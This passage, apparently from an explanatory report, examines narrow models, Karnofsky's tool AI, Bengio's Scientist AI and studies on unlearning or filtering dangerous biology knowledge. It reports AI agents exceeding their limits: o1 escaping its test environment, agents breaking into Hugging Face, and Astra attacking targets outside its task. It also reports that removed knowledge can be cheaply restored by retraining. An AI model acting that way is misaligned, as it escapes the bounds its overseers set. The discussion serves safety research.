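A developer could instead train a general model and then remove everything outside the chosen field. This is hard because networks usually spread a skill across many neurons and use the same neurons for several skills.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated hard puzzles, A and B, along with their easy parts. They then tried to keep A and remove B by pruning, which means deleting the neurons that contribute least to A. The pruned network could often recover after a little extra training on A. But even when they had deleted as many neurons as A could tolerate, they could often restore some of the network's ability at B. The results varied a lot between networks, and some lost B completely.

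They got a better result by adding regularisation, a penalty that discourages the network from using more neurons than it needs. During further training on A, the network had to minimise this total:

error on A + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the neurons)

The "size" of a neuron is the square root of the sum of its squared connection strengths, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a neuron does little for A, the penalty for keeping it exceeds the benefit, so training shrinks all its connections towards zero together. After training with this penalty, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing A, and they could no longer restore B at any level of pruning.

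The next experiment used a more realistic example, a network that recognises handwritten digits. The narrow task was to recognise only the even ones, with at least 97 per cent accuracy. One alternative to pruning was distillation, in which a small new network learns to copy a large one's answers. For the same amount of data, regularisation plus pruning and pruning followed by retraining both gave smaller networks than distillation did. Aggressive pruning could reliably reach 97 per cent with fewer than 25 neurons in the hidden layers, unlike distillation or training from scratch.

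Finally, they tested a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on predicting Python code. Plain pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient than regularisation, and it beat distillation and training from scratch. But after some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. So the researchers found no separate set of "Python neurons" that a developer could keep.

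These results are encouraging for anyone who wants small, cheap specialist models, but they are weaker evidence about safety. A model with about 1 billion parameters is tiny beside MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion. More importantly, Michaud and colleagues showed that an unwanted skill was gone only for the artificial puzzles, and didn't check whether the digit networks and the language model had lost their other skills. A developer who prunes a general model into a biology specialist would need to know that it can no longer plan a cyberattack, and these experiments can't provide that assurance.

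Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow models depend on what makes today's models general. This resembles Epoch AI's distinction between "contingent" and "deep" worlds. In a contingent world, a developer should in principle be able to transfer the useful skills to a smaller model. In a deep world, it may be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

### Competition from general models

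General models are meanwhile doing more science themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. TechRadar reports that a mathematician at Anthropic believes he has solved the Riemann hypothesis with an experimental version of Claude. That would be even more important if it holds up, but he still has to produce a readable explanation and persuade other mathematicians.

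Anthropic also announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something valuable, but this should not count as a discovery by an AI working alone.

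Laboratory work gives firmer evidence of breadth. Chan and colleagues describe Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 planned and ran chemical reactions on automated equipment. In another system, BioMARS, AI agents used a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. Claude has also designed new protein binders without human direction, and experiments confirmed them. AlphaProteo is a narrow system built for that same task.

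Narrow models still have a more solid record in biology than general models do, because laboratories around the world use AlphaFold's predictions and can check them against experiments. The most spectacular claims for general models are in mathematics, where some await verification. But general models, unlike AlphaFold, can choose a problem, write the software, run the experiment and decide what to try next, and they can use AlphaFold as they do so. If progress depends mainly on doing those things faster, as Amodei thinks, narrow tools used by people will probably fall behind.

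Narrow models may compete better on price. Microsoft claims that its specialised programming model achieves 96 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at 5 per cent of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* cautions that such comparisons use selected tests and that discounts may explain some of the price advantage. It adds that a model specialised for everyday programming won't be as good at advanced mathematics or scientific research. Such a model may suit a company with a well-defined task, but probably not one that wants an AI scientist.

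Suleyman himself worries that developers of less safe systems could progress faster and operate more freely, and says preventing this will take coordination between companies and governments. Without it, others could still build dangerous general systems even if careful developers built excellent narrow ones.

### Which risks narrowing removes

A model whose abilities are all confined to one field avoids most of the risk of loss of control. AlphaFold can't deceive its operators, copy itself or resist being switched off, and making it much better at predicting protein structures wouldn't change that. In the two-ability example, it scores high on science and almost zero on autonomy. A general model tuned for medicine doesn't offer the same protection, because it may keep the abilities it would need for a takeover.

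A narrow model's safety also depends on its field. If a model that knows only how to attack computers runs as an agent, that skill could help it escape from the computers that hold it. Suleyman wants separate limits on what an AI knows and what it may do.

Limiting a model to one field does much less to prevent misuse, because the user supplies the goal and the planning. It does help somewhat, since a model limited to biology can't help anyone break into a bank. But the better that model gets at virology, the more it could help a skilled person make a pathogen, and a biological weapon is among the most likely ways to cause millions of deaths. Narrow models for reading X-rays or designing batteries are much less worrying. A developer who builds a narrow model to design vaccines still has to decide who may use it.

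## Would an AI that answers but does not act be safe enough?

A developer could also leave an AI's knowledge alone and limit what it does. The AI might know as much about viruses, software and politics as any expert, but it would only answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. In the two-ability example, this would combine a lot of science with very little autonomy.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

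Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this kind of AI in 2012 and called it "tool AI". His example was Google Maps. The program scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought the program had no reason to trick the driver, because it wasn't pursuing any result of its own.

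Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents before disagreeing with him. Both first work out which action would most increase some quantity, such as the number of patients cured. A tool then explains its findings to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate these two steps, and Karnofsky believed they could do so for nearly all existing software. He expected the same to be true of AGI.

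But an answer can also affect the world. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion of Karnofsky's idea, gives the extreme example of a medical AI that chooses its report by predicting how the patient will react. It forecasts an agonising death because this will drive the patient to kill himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Another participant replied that this AI is still essentially an agent, because a real tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it.

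The example is far-fetched, but it shows that taking away an AI's robots and internet connection is not enough to make it safe. Safety also depends on whether the AI chooses its words because they are accurate or because of what readers will do next.

*Tools want to become agents* raises a subtler problem, which arises when someone wants the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources available. The AI itself is one of the most useful resources, so the best plan may be to let it run the project. The user can refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan.

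### Bounded services and three dangerous properties

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a looser version of the idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third check the circuit designs. Some services act, but none has long-term goals for the world as a whole. The collection can still be general, because it can develop a new service whenever people need one.

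According to Gwern, Drexler expects such narrow tools to outcompete agents economically, despite the advantages of agents. He still takes concerns about agents seriously, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that their importance is "assumed, not debated". His model describes how people could get the benefits without building a powerful agent, but someone else could still build one.

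Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely capable but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. By this test, a chatbot can be both general and intelligent as long as it only answers and doesn't act on its own. The test allows a lot of useful AI, but each property is a matter of degree, so someone still has to decide how much of each is too much.

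In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same work, Aguirre argues that people would lose control of systems with all three properties. Part of his argument is that power is a means to almost any goal. He also thinks people would hand over control voluntarily. For example, an executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice may end up doing little more than clicking "yes, go ahead".

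### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a much more detailed design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world, which differs slightly from Aguirre's three-part division. They argue that most kinds of loss of control require all three. Their design aims for high intelligence but removes the goals and restricts the AI's actions to giving probabilities.

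The system has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories that could explain the data, stated as causes and effects. An "inference machine" then estimates how likely an answer is to be true, taking all the plausible theories into account. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it explains the data and how simple it is:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

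After scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, the inference machine averages over the theories:

probability of an answer = sum of (weight of each theory × probability of the answer if that theory is true)

Suppose two theories explain a drug's test results equally well, but one takes two more bits to write down. The longer theory gets a quarter of the shorter one's weight, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If the shorter theory puts the chance of liver damage at 1 per cent and the longer one puts it at 60 per cent, the AI's answer is the weighted average, 12.8 per cent. An AI that used only the likelier theory would answer 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the design to be cautious. No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average, and they expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

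The design also changes how an AI learns from human writing. Today's chatbots learn to continue a text as its author might have. People write in pursuit of their own goals, including survival, so an AI that imitates them may pick up those goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes recording that a certain person made a claim and having the AI estimate separately whether the claim is true. The paper sets out what this conversion of the data has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished method.

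In this later version, an "Explainer" proposes intermediate statements and a "Predictor" estimates how probable they are. To assess a mathematical conjecture, for example, the Explainer might sketch a proof. If the Predictor rates the sketch as probably sound, it can assign the conjecture a higher probability than it could by guessing directly.

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with training assistants to please users, which can teach them to flatter. Developers would train a Scientist AI on a fixed set of data and wouldn't choose between versions based on the results of using them. Even if a Predictor could swing an election to make its forecast come true, training wouldn't reward it for doing so. Users could also ask what would happen in an imagined world where the AI didn't exist.

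Ordinary code that people can inspect runs any searches or other tools the system needs. Before the system acts or releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much doing so would raise the chance of harm. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop this design. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the organisation's formal argument. A Predictor could help cause a disaster that takes many steps only if it underestimated the harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way, so that the system let each step through. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that very few possible Predictors would do this by chance, and that training does not reward any of them for doing it.

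They express this as an upper limit:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is based on Predictors chosen at random, before any training, and grouped by how closely they match the ideal answers. It is the share of dangerous Predictors in the group where that share is highest. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor after training would be at most one in 10,000.

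These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. The conclusion follows easily from the two numbers, so the dispute is about whether both are small. It is plausible that random errors rarely add up to a coherent plot, but training could accidentally make such errors more common to some extent, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. An honest Predictor could also miss a danger that its data didn't reveal. The argument doesn't cover isolated mistakes, several Predictors interacting, or agents that people build on top of one.

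There is little practical evidence either way yet. In 2025 Bengio, Cohen and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. LawZero's list of research includes an experiment in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

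Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported on 10 November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would monitor other companies' AIs and block actions it considers too risky. If LawZero follows its 2025 plan, it will build this early version from an existing model, and the result would lack the full design's protection against imitating people. LawZero now has the money to attempt more. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* says the C$300 million will pay for researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin.

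### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern thinks agents will outcompete tools, for two reasons. The first is that people want the work done, not advice on how to do it. An investor, for example, would rather have the money than a good tip.

A human in the loop also slows a system down. If an overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, better software cannot more than double the system's speed. As the software improves, the incentive to remove the person grows. Something similar happened in "advanced chess", in which people and programs play together. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, winning increasingly depended on the opposing human making a mistake, sometimes just clicking on the wrong square.

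His other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. An AI that can choose its own data, computations and experiments can learn more from the same effort. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and we want to find that dose to within about 1 milligram. Testing doses at random might take around a thousand tests. If we instead test the middle of the remaining range each time, ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

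Gwern also offers a simple proof that an agent can do everything a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It also concerns performance, not safety. An AI that can do more has more ways to do harm, which is why people proposed tools.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that developers may be unable to keep an AI tool-like even if they want to. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, a developer can't simply leave out Karnofsky's second step.

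### Does good science need an agent?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reply that an AI can design good experiments without having goals of its own. In the toxicity example, an AI can follow the rule "test the middle dose" without wanting to change the world. A Scientist AI could calculate which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could then decide whether to run it. This answers much of Gwern's argument about intelligence. Many of the "actions" he lists, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a hard problem, take place inside the computer and give an AI very little power over anyone.

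Learning by trial and error is harder to replace, and both sides cite AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Gwern points out that it first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues emphasise that it could generate its practice games from the rules. They want a world model to supply practice data in the same way. But nobody has a complete set of rules for a living cell, as we do for Go. A Scientist AI would still depend on real experiments to improve its theories, even if it didn't perform them itself.

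The argument about speed is much weaker for medicine than for trading. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and people spend six months of that reading the AI's suggestions and approving experiments. Removing those people would save at most 5 per cent of the time. The saving would be larger in research that consists of thousands of quick computer experiments, where waiting for a person's approval could take longer than running the experiment.

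None of this would stop a company from building agents for more profitable uses. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that any method of making AI safe carries the same danger, since others could use it to build something unsafe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope governments would find it easier to restrict dangerous agents if people could get many of AI's benefits without them.

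They would also use Scientist AI to check agents that others build anyway, but they say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Gwern is right that agents become more intelligent than tools, this safeguard would fail when people most needed it.

### What the power to act has added

The economic half of Gwern's prediction has held up well. In 2026 the leading AI labs sell agents that can work for hours on programming and other tasks, and they train their models specifically for this.

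His claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, points out that a model gets most of its data about the world while learning to imitate human writing, which doesn't require it to act. So a model can gain a great deal of knowledge without agency. But the developers of the best models still make that knowledge more useful by using trial and error to teach the models to reason through problems, use software and give answers that people approve of. Nobody has put similar resources into a Scientist AI, so we don't know how far behind those models it would be.

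Incidents in 2026 show what can go wrong when AIs act. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face. In a later simulation by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An AI tool that only answers has a real advantage here. It might have suggested the same attacks, but a person would have had to carry them out and could have refused. However, both cases involved hacking, so we can't infer from them how often an agent would behave this way in a biology laboratory. AISI's agents also ran without OpenAI's usual filters against cyberattacks.

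Bengio blames the training, arguing that trial and error produces systems that seek goals and that imitation adds human goals nobody chose. He expects such behaviour to become more severe as AIs get more capable, unless developers change how they train them. He presents this as a hypothesis, and he leads the organisation building the alternative. Still, his explanation fits the incidents better than mere incompetence does, because a successful break-in takes considerable skill.

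### When a correct answer helps an attacker

Bengio told CBS News in November 2026 that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether people's or the AI's own. Scientist AI addresses only the AI's own goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still use it to design a biological weapon or write propaganda. LawZero also says its safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

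A user could even turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, having a simple program do it, reporting the result and asking again. Each answer might be honest, and the AI would still have no goal of its own, but the combined system would pursue the user's goal.

The proposed remedy is to have the Predictor estimate the danger of each answer before releasing it. This should work for blatant requests, but it is much harder to apply when an answer is useful to almost everyone who asks. Suppose a million researchers and one murderer ask why a virus won't grow, and the AI can't tell them apart. The chance that any one answer goes to the murderer is about one in a million. If the AI withheld only answers with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, it would answer everyone, including the murderer. A limit strict enough to stop him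 would also stop the researchers.

The check also does nothing if the person in charge of the AI removes it. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that even a question-answering AI that works perfectly could give its operator enormous power, which the operator might not use for the common good. A government that wanted to rule permanently could have its officials follow the AI's advice.

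Removing an AI's goals and its ability to act therefore makes loss of control less likely but does little to prevent misuse. Better accuracy could even make misuse worse. The novices in the laboratory trial often got bad advice from chatbots, but an attacker could use an AI that gave accurate probabilities to learn which steps were likely to fail before wasting weeks on them.

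## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a capable model?

An attacker can't get good advice from an AI that lacks the relevant knowledge. A developer could therefore try to train a model that has knowledge of medicine, chemistry and programming but very little knowledge of weapon-making.

Trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model is also the most direct way to test the claim that a model learns dangerous abilities by learning beneficial ones. If a model can learn about dangerous pathogens from ordinary biology, then a model that has never read about those pathogens should still do fairly well on questions about them. Researchers can train two models of the same size with the same computing power and change only what the models read. This comparison provides better evidence than the correlations between test scores, which computing power alone could explain.

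Researchers have tried three methods. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Confinement lets the model learn the material but directs that knowledge into a chosen set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the developer later deletes.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it takes the least computation to try. One common technique, RMU, trains the model further on two kinds of text, as Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. On text about the unwanted subject, training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern, so the rest of the network receives little but noise. On all other text, training keeps the activity as it was.

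A model trained to unlearn a subject does badly on it afterwards, but the knowledge may still be there. To check, researchers train the model on the subject again and measure how much text it needs to catch up with an ordinary model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used RMU, an unlearning method, to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. It caught up after 13 million tokens (words or parts of words), while a model that had never read the biology articles needed 85 million.

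Rathi and Radford got a similar result when they removed medicine. At first, their RMU models predicted medical text much worse than models trained on filtered data. But the largest RMU model needed about a thirteenth as many tokens as the best filtered model of the same size to recover the knowledge. A model that performs worse at first can therefore be much closer to recovering what was removed.

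Another technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that even retraining the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles made the technique stop working. A company that adapted such a model for a harmless purpose might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. The paper quotes earlier research explaining that further training usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities themselves in place.

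This weakness matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and retrain them. It doesn't show that dangerous knowledge is inseparable from the rest of what a model knows. Keeping such knowledge out of a model during training is easier than removing it afterwards.

### Filtering the data first

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biological weapons and related laboratory work.

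Their filter has two stages. The first uses a keyword list to flag every document that contains at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and keeps the other 92 per cent or so. In the second, a small language model, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, classifies the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove. Both stages together use less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training does.

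The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For most of the training, they used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, 8.4 per cent of the total. They used both stages only in the final phase of training for one of the models.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the weapons-related biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should give 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46 per cent. Before testing, they therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, they also had the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

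On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking reduced scores further. The filtered models' results on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed. So a model can learn a great deal about the world without picking up this knowledge, and it doesn't need it to do well on most other subjects.

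The filtered models also resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the unwanted subject, more than ten times what the unlearning methods could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues admit this is not much in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. Finding suitable text might be harder. *The WMDP Benchmark*'s questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons information.

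### The harmless documents that go too

Filtering also removes a lot of text that has nothing to do with weapons. In the final phase of training, the keyword list flagged 9.4 per cent of the documents. The second stage cleared nearly half of these, leaving 5 per cent of all documents to remove.

Even in the second stage, only 44 per cent of the documents flagged are relevant, though it catches 98 per cent of the relevant ones, according to Shilov and colleagues. If the 44 per cent rate held in the final phase of training, only about 2 documents in 100 were about the unwanted subject, and the keyword list removed more than four documents for every one that was.

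The general tests showed little harm from filtering, but they may have missed the harm that matters most here. O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary school and college biology separately and left virology out of that test because it overlapped too much with the questions about weapons. This was reasonable for their purpose, but vaccine developers need virology, so the results don't show whether a filtered model would still be useful for their work.

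Rathi and Radford tried to filter training data more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a long article on farming has two sentences about a disease, the model can still train on the rest. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tested the method by removing medical knowledge while trying to keep knowledge of biology.

For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing documents did. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little knowledge of biology and nothing noticeable in other subjects. Such models often answered people's everyday health questions with nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

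Their method still depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling errors, filtering quickly became less effective. Removing more text partly made up for a poor classifier, but it also made the models worse at everything else.

### Does filtering still work in larger models?

In the experiments so far, filtering has removed more of the unwanted knowledge from larger models, even though they learn more from less text and might be able to fill in the gaps that filtering leaves. Rathi and Radford found this pattern in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

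Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest an explanation. A small model mostly learns how language works, which it can learn from text on any subject. A large model has already learned this, so more of its further progress comes from facts about particular subjects. If the filter has removed those facts, the model can't learn them from anything else.

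This is fairly strong evidence that general understanding does not automatically supply dangerous knowledge. If it did, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should have shrunk as the models got larger.

But these models are tiny by current standards. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest one Roland and colleagues trained. Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. As a mild precedent, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through its English training data. Nobody has tested whether something similar would happen with weapons knowledge in a frontier model.

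### Confining knowledge to parameters that a developer can delete

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. Confinement is meant to handle such mistakes better. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of controlling which parts of a network each training example can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking.

They begin by reserving a small share of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject, which in their main experiment was biology. During training, the treatment of each example depends on its label:

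| Training example | Parameters the model uses to read it | Parameters it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | Only the ordinary ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for biology keeps biology out of the ordinary parameters, and the rule for other subjects trains the model to work without the reserved parameters. When training ends, the developer sets all the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they contain.

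Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

The researchers measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text, so a high loss on biology means the removal worked. For any given level of general knowledge, the model with confinement had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. By the end of training, it also predicted text about medicine, chemistry and the environment better than the strictly filtered model, but not as well as the weakly filtered one.

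The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 to 6 per cent, so a developer would need about that much more computing power to reach the same level. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, they needed these amounts of text to catch up with an ordinary model:

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
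| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Confinement | 92 million tokens |

Confinement was about seven times as durable as unlearning, but no more durable than strict filtering. Its main advantage is that it works well even when labels are missing.

In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. The labelled stories had already made those parameters good at Spanish, so training on the unlabelled stories mostly changed the same parameters.

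This is an impressive result, but English and Spanish are easy to tell apart because they use mostly different words. A paper on how a virus infects cells might use the same words whether its readers want to make vaccines or weapons.

Roland and colleagues also used confinement, but they added a separate module to the network for each of four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, which a developer could offer to different users. At every size they tested, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out the subject. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, so the results for the largest models are less certain.

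When only half of the training data was labelled, confinement worked much better than filtering. After removal, the confined model was about as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. Perfect removal would give 0, so even 60 per cent leaves a good deal behind. Much of the remainder is probably knowledge of ordinary language, which helps a model predict text on any subject. The score doesn't measure how much of the remainder would be useful to an attacker.

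### Removing viruses from models of proteins

Models trained on biological sequences provide a stricter test, because they learn from proteins or DNA directly rather than from text about them. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters based on ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of the data. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect people, or 0.11 per cent.

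In one test, Maiwald and colleagues had the models predict how mutations affect a protein, then calculated the rank correlation between each model's predictions and laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 among unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 among models trained without viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both groups.

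The filtered models got almost all of the benefit of greater size on non-viral proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. The gain on viral proteins could mean that learning about other proteins teaches a model something about viruses. The viral result is also an average across families that varied widely. One family accounted for most of the damage from filtering, and some others were almost unaffected.

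Maiwald and colleagues found more direct evidence of such transfer when they trained their largest filtered model further on laboratory data about non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63 per cent of the original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33 per cent on another. The unfiltered model improved less with the same training but stayed ahead, so the training only partly made up for the missing data.

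Retraining on the missing proteins also undid the protection cheaply. It restored nearly all of the lost performance, and even for the largest model the computing cost less than $80. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, so an attacker would avoid the cost of collecting it. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped a similar cost would protect language models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

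Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, has similar weaknesses. Maiwald and colleagues note that James Black and others showed that retraining can improve some of its dual-use abilities. Black's team couldn't measure how much of the lost ability retraining restored, because nobody has a version of Evo 2 trained without the filter for comparison.

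Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that retraining could restore some of what Evo 2's filter had removed. What the model learned about some viruses carried over easily to closely related species, but hardly at all to more distant groups. They also found some useful information about viruses in Evo 2 before any retraining, but they had to use laboratory data on viruses to read it out, so some of what they measured may have come from that data.

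Together these experiments suggest that the abilities are partly linked. A model can learn something about viruses from data on the rest of biology, but it learns far more from data on viruses.

### Facts are easier to remove than skills

Nearly all of these experiments measure what a model knows about a subject. Rathi and Radford point out that knowledge and capability are different. Their classifier finds text about medicine, but it would let through other text that might also make a model better at medicine.

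General skills are probably much harder to remove than specific knowledge. Documents about a particular virus are a small and recognisable part of the training data, but a model could learn to plan an experiment or find the fault in a procedure from almost any technical subject. A developer couldn't filter out all that material and still have a capable scientific model. Michaud and colleagues' difficulty in cutting a narrow model out of a general one also suggests that general skills are hard to remove, since networks often spread a skill across many neurons. But this is an inference, because none of these studies tried to remove planning or reasoning from a model while keeping its scientific knowledge.

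Filtering also seems to work poorly on behavioural tendencies. Other researchers who removed toxic writing from the training data sometimes ended up with models that were easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, but not for tendencies that require no special knowledge.

If that is right, filtering will help much more with misuse than with loss of control. An AI doesn't need to know about viruses to deceive its operators. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could filter out text about how they test and monitor AIs, so that a model would know less about how to avoid detection. They expect their results to extend to this kind of filtering, but they haven't tested it.

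### Vaccine researchers need the same knowledge

Roland and colleagues accept that a harmful ability may be impossible to separate cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily, and they give biological weapons and vaccines as an example. They cite earlier work for this overlap and didn't test it themselves. Their virology module contains the whole subject, so deleting it also removes knowledge that a vaccine researcher would use.

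The other experiments also separate one subject from another rather than good uses from bad ones. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, which vaccine designers want to know. Nobody seems to have trained a model that is excellent at designing vaccines but poor at designing pathogens, or shown that it can't be done.

A developer might accept this loss, because most research on cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's doesn't depend on knowing how to make a virus more dangerous. A model without that knowledge could still be very valuable, and specialists in infectious disease could use a different one. But the separation is imperfect even outside infectious disease, because the questions O'Brien and colleagues used to measure dangerous knowledge include some about the viruses used in gene therapy.

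### Looking up what the model never learned

A model may not need to remember a fact that someone can show it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the abstract, but every defence failed when the researchers combined retraining with access to the text.

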